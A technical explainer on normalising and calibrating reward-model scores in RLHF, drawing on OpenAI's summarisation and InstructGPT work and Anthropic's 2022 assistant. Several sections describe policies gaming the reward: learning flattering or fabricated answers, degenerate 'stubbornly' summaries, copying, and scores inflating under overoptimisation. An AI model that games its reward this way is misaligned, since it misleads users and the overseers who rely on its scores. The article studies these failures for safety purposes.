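# Calibration and normalisation of reward-model outputs, and why they cannot correct a misaligned criterion

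## What a reward-model score means and what can be done to it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its score, which represents how good the response is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, use these scores in post-training, which turns a model that merely continues text into one that answers people's questions. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can pick the better of two answers, and a reward model generalises from many such choices to answers that no person has read. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also draw several responses and keep the one with the highest score, or report the average score as a measure of quality.

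A raw reward-model score has no natural zero, its spread differs from one model to the next, and a score of 2 does not mean "twice as good as 1". Two kinds of adjustment are common. Normalisation changes the origin, scale or shape of the scores using their own statistics, for instance by subtracting their average. Calibration uses labels to adjust the score until it correctly predicts a stated quantity. For example, if the score is meant to predict approval, raters should approve of 80 per cent of the responses that score 0.8. The score's criterion is the quantity that the labels record, such as a rater's approval or the correctness of an answer. Neither adjustment changes the criterion. If raters like flattery, a reward model can learn with perfect accuracy to rank flattering answers first. Its scores can then be well scaled and predict approval correctly while still ranking responses in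 an order that nobody would want on reflection.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the derivation. Every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its share of their combined strength, so an item with three times its rival's strength wins three times in four. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives the usual form:

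P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 between two scores corresponds to an even chance, a gap of 1 to about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 to about 88 per cent.

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into one number. For each pair in the data, they compute both scores and a loss, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, which amounts to finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable.

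Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding a constant c to both has no effect, because (r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b). Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model that added 50 points to every answer to a cookery prompt would fit the data equally well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that the data identify only differences in reward, and that practitioners must either impose a normalisation or read the scores purely as comparisons.

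The scale of the scores is less arbitrary than their origin, though it is hard to interpret. Doubling every score would turn a predicted 73 per cent preference into 88 per cent, which would fit the data differently. The raters' inconsistency fixes the scale. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons of the Bradley-Terry kind reveal how much better one option is than another, whereas noiseless comparisons reveal only the order. They add that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed structure, and on unlimited data. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each rater has a reliability factor that multiplies the score gap. If nobody measures that factor, it becomes part of the scores, and hurried raters will produce smaller gaps than careful raters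 with the same tastes.

Some scores have a nominal unit. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from labels such as "correct" and "incorrect" and return a probability of correctness. Lambert also describes LLM judges, which are language models instructed to grade a response. A score of 0.8 from either has an apparent meaning that a Bradley-Terry score of 0.8 lacks. Checking the score's calibration shows whether that meaning is accurate.

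### Training against a score, and picking by it

For the mathematics, a language model is a probability distribution over the responses it might give to a prompt, and the literature calls this distribution the policy. Training against a reward model moves probability towards high-scoring responses. With nothing to hold it back it would move all of the probability onto the top scorer, including any response that the reward model badly overrates. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between the policy in training and the policy at the start. The training goal becomes

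average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, give the policy that maximises it:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Rearranging the formula gives the score as r = β log(new probability / starting probability) + β log Z. Substituting this into the training goal shows that, for any policy, the goal equals β log Z minus β times that policy's divergence from the ideal one. The first term is fixed, so the goal is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the policy equals the ideal.

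Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the solution, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which Z absorbs. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β, because the score enters only as the ratio r / β. Real training only approximates this solution, and the approximation can depend on the scores in ways the formula does not show. For example, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows, by analysing the training gradient, that learning is slow wherever the scores of the policy's current responses hardly vary.

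Best-of-n needs no training. The developer draws n responses from the starting policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Amini and colleagues derive the resulting distribution and find that it depends on the score only through the probability that a random response from the starting policy would score lower. Any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves that probability unchanged, so cubing the scores or multiplying them by a thousand doesn't change which response is returned.

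In best-of-n sampling, n controls the pressure on the score. If each score is replaced by its percentile among the starting policy's responses, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the winner's percentile u the density n·u^(n−1), which has a mean of n / (n + 1). With n = 16, the winner is on average at the 94th percentile, whatever units the reward model uses. Best-of-n has no explicit penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) counts this as a possible advantage, because a penalty requires developers to estimate the divergence from limited samples, and training can exploit errors in the estimate. In its experiments, the estimated divergence did not register large changes in response length. Amini and colleagues show that the two methods meet at the extremes,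 since only the top-scoring response remains as n grows without limit or as β shrinks to zero.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose, for example, that a user asks a question containing a false assumption, and the language model has three possible answers. The first corrects the assumption, the second goes along with it, and the third goes along with it and fabricates a source. Their probabilities before training are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 3, but their true values to the user are 1, 0 and −1. The expected true value before training is therefore 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

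With β = 1, training multiplies the three probabilities by e, e² and e³, giving 1.90, 1.85 and 1.00. Dividing by their sum, 4.75, gives the new probabilities: 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The average score rises from 1.35 to 1.81, but the expected true value falls to 0.19.

| Method and scores | Accurate | Agreeable but wrong | Fabricated | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
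| Training, scores 1, 2, 3, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Training, scores −1, 0, 1, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Training, scores 0.5, 1, 1.5, β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Training, scores 1, 2, 3, β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Best of 4, any of these scores | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Best of 16, any of these scores | 0.003 | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.56 |

Subtracting 2 from every score changes nothing. Halving the scores improves the result from 0.19 to 0.45, but only because the policy moves less, and doubling β has exactly the same effect. The policy is still worse than it was before training. In this example the true value is always 2 minus the score, so every positive scale does some damage, and smaller scales do less. Best-of-n returns the fabricated answer whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 19 per cent of the time with four draws and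 56 per cent with sixteen. Shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't change those figures.

### Which changes leave the ordering of policies intact

The example compares a few particular transformations. A general result covers all of them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider an agent that moves through a series of situations, takes an action in each and collects reward as it goes, and they rank policies by the total reward (with later rewards discounted) that each earns on average. Two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if one can reach the second from the first by combining three operations:

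- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- "potential shaping", which gives each situation a value and pays the agent the change in that value at each step, so that over a whole episode the payments cancel except for an amount that the starting point fixes;
- moving reward around among the possible random outcomes of an action while keeping that action's average reward the same.

Most of this theory is unnecessary for a reward model that scores a single complete response. The episode ends after one action, writing the response, and no random outcome follows, so there are no outcomes among which to redistribute reward. Potential shaping only adds a constant that depends on the prompt, and every policy receives the same constant. The remaining rule is that the new score must equal the old score times one positive number, the same for all prompts, plus a constant that may vary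 by prompt. A multiplier that varied by prompt would break this rule because it would change how much a gain on one prompt counts against a loss on another.

An increasing transformation outside this rule preserves the order of single responses but can change the order of policies. Suppose one policy always gives the agreeable answer, which scores 2, and another chooses with equal probability between the accurate answer and the fabricated one, which score 1 and 3 in some order. Both policies average 2. Raising the top score from 3 to 10 lifts the second policy's average to 5.5, and lowering it to 2.1 drops that average to 1.55, although the three answers keep their ranks in both cases. Skalse and colleagues connect this to the economic theory of choice under risk, in which only positive rescaling and shifts of the total reward preserve preferences over gambles.

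KL-penalised training is stricter still. At a fixed β, the only change to the scores that doesn't affect the result is adding a constant for each prompt, since rescaling them changes how far the policy moves from the reference model. In all of these cases, numerical closeness doesn't show whether two reward functions are equivalent. Skalse and Abate point out that two reward functions can differ by an arbitrarily small amount and rank policies in opposite orders, or differ enormously and rank all policies the same way.

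### Calibration and how to measure it

A reward model's scores are calibrated if they mean what they appear to mean. *SWE-RM* (2025), which concerns reward models for software-engineering agents, defines calibration for a criterion with two outcomes: among all outputs with score α, the proportion that succeed is α. For a graded criterion, such as completeness on a scale from 0 to 1, the average grade of outputs with score α is α.

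Evaluators usually check calibration with a reliability curve. They sort outputs into bins by score and plot the average outcome in each bin against the average score. Calibrated scores follow the diagonal, and a curve below it means the scores are too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by each bin's share of the outputs. Suppose 300 responses score 0.6 and raters approve of 180 of them, while 100 score 0.9 and raters approve of 70. The first bin has no gap, and the second has a gap of 0.2 and holds a quarter of the data, so the ECE is 0.05.

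An evaluator measuring calibration on pairwise comparisons has to account for the order of each pair. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always stores the preferred item second, so every label is the same and its ten-bin reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes each comparison in both orders, with opposite labels.

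A low ECE does not show that a score can distinguish good responses from bad. A score that gave every response the overall approval rate would have an ECE of zero but be useless for choosing among them. Researchers therefore report accuracy alongside ECE. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 69.6 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 26.7 per cent for an unmodified 32-billion-parameter language model, compared with 90.9 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 5.2 per cent for the best version of its own reward model. Both measures improved in this case, but either can improve without the other.

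Repairing a miscalibrated score usually means fitting a curve from old scores to new ones on labelled examples. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve, sigmoid(a × score + b), and chooses the a and b that make the labels most probable. *WildReward* (2026) applies it to the difference between two responses' scores on part of RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, fits a and b on half of the data, and measures an ECE of 2.76 per cent on the other half. Isotonic regression requires only that the curve never fall. It starts with the average label at each score and, wherever a higher score has a lower average, merges the neighbouring groups and gives them a common value, repeating until the averages never fall. If the approval rates in three equally large groups, in order of score, are 30, 60 and 50 per cent, the upper two merge at 55 per cent.

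These methods are limited because they use only the score and never reverse its order. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which compares recalibration methods for LLM judges, restricts the Platt slope a to values between 0 and 50, so the fitted curve can flatten a judge's ranking but cannot reverse it. A Platt curve with a positive slope leaves every best-of-n choice unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties but otherwise preserves the ranking.

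### What a calibration claim has to name

A claim that a reward model is calibrated is incomplete unless it names the criterion. The calibration figure from *WildReward* is good, but it measures agreement with a benchmark's record of which response is better, not whether that response was true or good for the person who received it.

A calibration claim must also name its distribution, meaning the prompts and responses used to fit and check the score. The same score can be right on average for one model's outputs and wrong for another's. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examines process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. It finds that they overestimate the chances of success when a weaker model wrote the steps, because the score does not account for which model has to finish the problem. In *Pause and Reflect* (2026), a system answers only when its confidence passes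 a threshold set to keep errors below a target. When the threshold was set on an easier dataset and tested on a harder one, two of the three models made errors at several times the target rate. Refitting on 25 labelled prompts from the new dataset brought errors back under control every time, though the system then answered fewer questions.

Optimisation makes this problem worse, because training is meant to change the distribution of outputs. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, construct a case with one good output and a set of bad ones. The good output has true reward 0 and the bad ones −1, but the judge scores the good output 0 and the bad ones slightly higher. Suppose the starting policy produces a bad output once in a hundred times and the judge gives it +1. The judge's average error on samples from that policy is only 0.02, because the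 bad outputs are too rare to affect the calibration check. But training favours outputs with higher scores, so with β = 0.1 the ideal policy from the formula above produces bad outputs 99.6 per cent of the time.

That outcome does not always occur. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains a small language model against a calibrated judge and compares the judge's scores with an answer key on all 25,600 responses from each run. For 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The changing policy's own output is the right place to measure this gap, and the measurement was possible because the problems had an answer key.

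Lastly, a claim about a score needs to state how the score will be used. A ranking needs only the correct order. A pass mark needs accuracy only near the threshold. A weighted sum of several scores needs them in comparable units, and a published estimate needs the score's absolute value to be right. Under the general test from Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity in a reward is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data would produce the same result in that use.

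A calibrated reward can still bias training. *SWE-RM* argues that such a reward adds no systematic bias to the average training update, which seems too strong. Suppose half the responses with a score of 0.7 sound confident and succeed 50 per cent of the time, while the other half sound hesitant and succeed 90 per cent of the time. The group succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so the score is perfectly calibrated, but training on it will still reward confidence too much and hesitation too little. The bias disappears only if the errors within each score level are unrelated to the features that training can change.

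### Three different faults

When a score leads to bad results, its units may be unsuitable, it may mispredict its criterion, or the criterion may differ from what people want. The three-answer example can illustrate each cause.

A reward model's scores can be in unsuitable units even when they put the answers in the right order with the right relative gaps. If the scores are the true values divided by 100 (0.01, 0 and −0.01) and β = 1, training barely changes the policy, and expected true value rises only from 0.65 to 0.653. If the scores are multiplied by 100, it rises to 0.87. Normalisation fixes this problem completely, and so would a smaller β.

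Suppose instead that raters who saw the answers scored 1, 2 and 3 would approve of the accurate one most. The reward model has then mispredicted its criterion, perhaps because agreeable answers in its training data also tended to be correct. Fresh approval labels would reveal the error, but calibrating the scores to those labels would not necessarily fix the ranking, because a curve that preserves the order of the scores cannot put the accurate answer on top. If approval matched true value exactly, isotonic regression on the starting policy's responses would give all three answers the same score of 0.65. Training on that flat score would leave the policy where it began, which is much better than 0.19. To rank the answers correctly, developers would have to retrain the reward model or give it information that the old score lacks.

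The remaining possibility is that the raters really like the fabricated answer best. If 73 per cent approve of the accurate answer, 88 per cent of the agreeable one and 95 per cent of the fabricated one, then scores of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 are perfectly calibrated. Their reliability curve lies on the diagonal, and more approval labels would only confirm them. Training on these scores lowers expected true value to 0.61 with β = 1 and to 0.11 with β = 0.1, while the average approval rate rises. Researchers call it overoptimisation when further increases in the score lower the quality it was meant to track, and with a criterion this misaligned it begins at the first step.

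The last two cases cannot be told apart from the reward model's scores alone, because the scores could be 1, 2 and 3 whether or not the raters would have chosen the accurate answer. Asking the raters settles which case it is. If they choose the fabricated answer, the problem can be discovered only outside the rating process, by someone who looks for the cited source and finds that it does not exist.

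## Centring and scaling the score: OpenAI's summarisation and InstructGPT models

Comparisons between responses don't determine the zero point of a reward model's score, so anyone training a policy against the score can choose one. OpenAI chose a different zero point in each of three early papers on RLHF for language models, and in one of them it also fixed the spread of the scores.

### Three choices of zero

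Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, and the team trained a reward model on their picks. To keep the scale consistent during training, the team then shifted and rescaled the scores so that the starting model's outputs, sampled across the task's prompts, had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In some runs the team kept collecting labels and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting with a new random output layer. Without normalisation, each retraining could have changed the mean and spread of the scores mid-run.

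In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, only on Reddit posts, each of which came with a summary by its author. After training the reward model, they shifted its scores so that these reference summaries averaged 0. They describe no change to the spread, so a one-point gap kept its Bradley-Terry meaning. They rely on that meaning when they report that the summaries they had filtered out of the data scored more than 0.5 points worse on average. A summary that scores 0.5 points lower than another has a 38 per cent chance of winning a comparison between them.

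In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They added a constant to the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0. They justified this by noting that the reward-model loss does not change when every score shifts by the same amount.

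A score of 0 therefore represented a typical output of the starting model in 2019, and a typical human-written text in the two later papers. But using one constant for a whole dataset sets only the overall average. The reward model can still have a different offset for each post, so a summary that scores 0 may be better than the human reference for one post and worse for another.

### What centring does during training

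All three teams trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates a response, and a separate value function estimates the expected score. PPO makes the response more likely if its score is above that estimate and less likely if it is below.

Suppose two responses to a prompt are equally likely and score 8 and 10. If the value function starts by predicting 0, both scores are well above the prediction, so PPO raises the probability of whichever response the policy samples. Over many samples, the better response still becomes more likely, because its probability is raised more and the probabilities must add up to one, but the early updates are mostly noise. After centring, the scores are −1 and 1, so the initial prediction of 0 matches their average and the first updates favour the better response.

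This benefit is smaller if the value function begins as a copy of the reward model, as it does in the work of both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues. Wherever the zero lies, the copy starts at about the right level at the end of a response, but it can be far off earlier in the response. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarisation work with open models and printed one reward model's output after each token (a word or piece of a word) of a summary. The output was around −5 for much of the text and reached 0.65 only at the token that marks the end, so no single constant can correct both levels.

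Centring also gives fixed penalties a sensible size. Ziegler and colleagues wanted each summary to contain a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens, where they could cut it off cleanly. They gave any summary without a line break in that range a score of −1, whatever the reward model's output. On their normalised scale, that is one standard deviation below the starting model's average.

A developer who combines a learned score with hand-set values can't treat the score's zero as arbitrary. Suppose that the starting policy fails to finish 10 per cent of its summaries, that every finished summary scores 0, and that β = 1. With a penalty score of −1 for unfinished summaries, the ideal policy leaves 4 per cent unfinished. If the finished summaries all scored −5 instead, the same −1 would act as a reward, and the ideal policy would leave 86 per cent unfinished. Adding a constant to every response's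 score would leave the ideal policy unchanged, but this shift of −5 applies only to the finished summaries.

The remaining benefit is that the reward curve is easier to interpret during training. If the human-written reference summaries average 0, the curve crosses 0 when the policy's summaries score as well as they do on average. On the scale that Ziegler and colleagues used, the curve shows the policy's gain over its starting point in standard deviations.

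### Scale and the KL coefficient

Dividing the scores by their standard deviation changes the ideal policy unless the KL coefficient β is divided by the same number, because only the ratio of score to β matters. If the raw scores have standard deviation s, training on the divided scores with coefficient β is the same problem as training on the raw scores with coefficient sβ. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.03 for Reddit summaries. Suppose one reward model's raw scores had a standard deviation of 2 and its replacement's had 0.5. Without normalisation, and with β unchanged, the replacement would have made the penalty four times as strong relative to the score.

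Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies against the same reward model, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. The policies ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the starting model (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05, which is equivalent to doubling every score, took the policy five times as far.

Ziegler and colleagues found that, even with a fixed scale and a fixed β, runs with different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model, and so were not comparable. For the two style tasks they therefore fixed the distance, at 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text, and let β vary. Their rule raises β when the policy is past the target distance and lowers it when the policy is short of it, by at most 2 per cent per step. Under a rule like this the scale of the scores hardly matters in the end, because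 doubling the scores leads the rule to double β.

Rescaling the scores is equivalent to changing the KL coefficient only when all prompts share one multiplier. Dividing each prompt's scores by their own standard deviation gives each prompt its own KL coefficient. Suppose there are two prompts, each with two equally likely responses. The responses to a request for a birthday greeting score −0.1 and 0.1, and the responses to a question about a drug dose score −2 and 2. With β = 1, the ideal policy gives the better greeting 55 per cent of the time and the better dose answer 98 per cent of the time. After the division, both pairs score −1 and 1, and the policy gives the better response to each prompt 88 per cent of the time. It does better on the greeting, where the choice hardly mattered, but gives the worse dose answer 12 per cent of the time instead of 2.

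Later pipelines differ mainly in where they get the mean and standard deviation. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) whitened the reward-model scores when training Meta's Llama 2 language models. For a single number, whitening means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, as Ziegler and colleagues did. If both statistics come from the current batch of training responses, the average whitened score is always 0, so it can't show progress. If the policy's responses also grow more alike and their scores bunch together, dividing by the shrinking standard deviation weakens the KL penalty relative to the score.

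Many pipelines of 2025 and 2026 use GRPO, a training method that computes the mean, and usually the spread, of the scores for a group of responses that the current policy writes to the same prompt. Dividing by the spread reweights prompts, as the greeting and the dose question illustrate.

### Asking people about the high-scoring summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far a policy can push the score before the score stops being informative. They trained policies with different KL coefficients against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human references, so the team could check the reward model's predicted win rate for each policy against the actual one.

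Labellers preferred the summaries produced after light optimisation to the earlier ones. As optimisation increased, their preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred. OpenAI's post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human references. Policies that pushed the score well beyond that level wrote worse summaries.

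Stiennon and colleagues print samples from a policy that had drifted to a KL divergence of 250, compared with 18 and 14 nats for the two final models. One post is by a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, which the human summary explains in one sentence. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a profane plea for help. Most of the other samples also contain the word "stubbornly", three question marks in a row and much the same plea. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

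Neither centring nor rescaling could have prevented this. Halving all the scores, for example, would only have moved the best result to half the value of β, and the summaries would have been the same.

The same paper compares optimising reward models with optimising ROUGE, a formula that measures word overlap with a reference summary. The team used best-of-n, with n as high as 2,048, so the score's units had no effect. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE, and at a substantially lower level, than under any of the reward models. A better ranking delayed the decline, and no change of units could have done so.

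The training data for the final reward model included more than 8,000 comparisons in which both summaries came from policies trained against the earlier reward model. New labels on such summaries can correct a reward model's errors about unfamiliar text, but they don't establish how far the next policy can be optimised before quality falls. Lambert treats it as a general pattern in RLHF that the training reward keeps rising while downstream quality peaks and then declines.

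### When the labellers liked the wrong thing

In that experiment the labellers rejected the bad summaries, so the reward model had mispredicted its criterion. Ziegler and colleagues had encountered a misaligned criterion a year earlier. Their labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 per cent on news articles. The model had mostly learned to copy, reproducing whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit and 98 per cent for news.

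Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The researchers also suspected that some labellers checked for copying because it was quick. On four-way comparisons of Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labellers 46 per cent of the time and with one another about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. They concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn. The reward model's scores had the intended mean of 0 and variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs, and normalising them did not reveal the problem.

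Stiennon and colleagues responded by training the labellers, answering their questions in a shared chat room and giving them regular feedback. On a subset of two-way comparisons, labellers then agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent).

InstructGPT's developers deliberately trained the reward model on a criterion that differed from their own aims. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because the team cared most about those. Training for helpfulness still improved truthfulness in some cases. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But the criteria conflict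 when, for example, a user asks for something harmful. On those requests, a reward model that predicted its training labels perfectly would still favour the helpful answer.

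## Calibrated preference probabilities: Anthropic's 2022 assistant and a 2026 judge

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 1 point more than another should win 73 per cent of comparisons between them. Centring the scores doesn't affect this prediction, and testing it requires new comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran this test while building a chat assistant at Anthropic, an AI company. When they then trained policies against the scores, the scores became less reliable as they rose.

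### Comparing score gaps with people's choices

Crowd workers chatted with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. Workers asking for help picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful reply, and the researchers counted the other as better. The main dataset held about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

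To check calibration, the team trained reward models on 65 per cent of the comparisons and tested them on the other 35 per cent. They measured how often workers had preferred the higher-scoring reply and plotted that rate against the score gap. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the points follow the Bradley-Terry curve, which reaches 95 per cent at a gap of 3. Reward models trained only on the helpfulness data followed this curve very closely. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly under-confident, so the higher-scoring reply won a little more often than the gap predicted. If the under-confidence was similar at every gap, multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above 1 would remove most of it.

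Bai and colleagues concluded that they could trust the scores as a training signal if users resembled the crowd workers and the scores stayed within the range that the check had covered. Under those conditions, if training robustly reached a given score, users would prefer the new policy at a predictable rate.

The reward models were less accurate towards the top of that range, with accuracy falling as the researchers raised the minimum score that both replies in a pair had to exceed. The researchers give three reasons: good replies differ in subtler ways, the training data contained few of them, and two replies from the top of the range tend to have similar scores. The last reason would lower accuracy even in a well-calibrated model, which should give each of two replies with nearly equal scores about a 50% chance of being preferred. So the fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the predicted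 probabilities were wrong for high-scoring replies.

However, a calibration curve that groups pairs only by their score gap could hide such an error. Suppose that 95 per cent of the pairs with a gap of 1 contain ordinary replies, and the higher-scoring reply wins 74 per cent of those comparisons. In the other 5 per cent, both replies score very highly, and the higher-scoring one wins only 54 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 73 per cent, as the formula predicts. Training then moves the policy towards very high scores, where a gap of 1 predicts the winner only slightly better than chance.

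### Training on one half of the data and checking with the other

Bai and colleagues looked for errors of this kind without paying for new labels. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's replies. Some of a reward model's errors come from accidents in its training data, and a model trained on different data is unlikely to share them. If a policy learns to exploit such an error, its score should rise on the model it trains against but not on the other.

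To make the two scores comparable, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. They repeated the experiment with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series they trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another against a reward model of the policy's own size. The KL penalty was almost absent, with a coefficient of 0.001, so even a policy 100 nats from its starting point lost only 0.1 points.

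The two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. They then diverged, and the reward model used for training gave the higher average score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter model.

A calibration check made before training therefore supports relying on the reward model only early in training. The held-out pairs came from earlier language models, and the reward model's predictions for those pairs did not get worse while its scores for the new policy became inflated.

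The experiment probably understates the problem. Both reward models were trained on data from the same crowd workers, who followed the same instructions, so the models could share mistakes. The policy might exploit those mistakes without opening a gap between the two scores. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such correlated failures make the result inconclusive. The replies could have stopped improving well before 150,000 samples while both scores continued to rise.

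### Asking the crowd workers again

For the final assistant, the team asked crowd workers to compare versions of the policy from different points in training. The reward model predicted significantly larger improvements than the workers' choices showed. Overoptimisation was only part of the cause, because the conversations also differed. During training, the policy added a single reply to a conversation that other models had begun, whereas in the human test the two versions being compared had also written all the earlier replies. Much of the discrepancy disappeared when the researchers used the reward model to score the conversations from the human test.

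They also point out that score gaps may not add up. Suppose version A beats version B 88 per cent of the time, and B beats version C equally often. Each win rate corresponds to a score gap of 2, so the gap between A and C should be 4, which means A would beat C 98 per cent of the time. The real rate could be lower even if both 88 per cent figures are right.

To remedy this, they collected new comparisons of replies from the latest policies and retrained the reward model about once a week. The final reward model agreed with workers on 74 per cent of comparisons between replies from the earliest models, 70 per cent between best-of-n selections, and 67 per cent between replies from RLHF policies. The task had become harder, but the new data still helped. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, workers preferred a policy whose reward model was trained on both old and new comparisons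 to one whose reward model was trained only on old ones.

New labels from the same crowd workers cannot correct a preference they really have. The researchers told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. Researchers and workers agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, well below the rate that Stiennon and colleagues reached with closely trained labellers.

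Another failure is harder to classify. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model scored the better reply higher 86 per cent of the time, but it was confidently wrong on three examples. In the worst, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply the assistant says it doesn't know, and in the other it gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the fluent reply much higher. Anthropic researchers had written that reply, and the reward model was trained only on text by language models, so the error may have come from unfamiliar text. Or the reward model may have correctly predicted which reply the crowd workers would prefer. Asking the workers to choose between the two replies would distinguish these possibilities.

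### Calibration on current benchmarks

Most items in the RewardBench 2 test set give a reward model four responses to a prompt, one of which is correct. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on its leaderboard in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. They converted each set of four scores into the probability that each response was the best. The usual method is to divide the exponential of each score by the sum of all four exponentials, so that scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. They then compared these probabilities with how often the responses were correct.

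Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for whether a response addressed the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is a matter of degree in the safety and relevance tasks, whereas a small error can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong.

The correlation could hardly be perfect, because doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

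The figures also depend heavily on whether the scores have been recalibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model on single answers from PPE, another benchmark. Passing the raw scores through the sigmoid function gave a probability of 0.90 where only 47 per cent of answers were correct, and the calibration error was 0.455. Such errors are unsurprising because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. Platt scaling with 100 labels cut the error to 0.073, but a correct answer still outscored an incorrect one only 71 per cent of the time, the same rate as before scaling.

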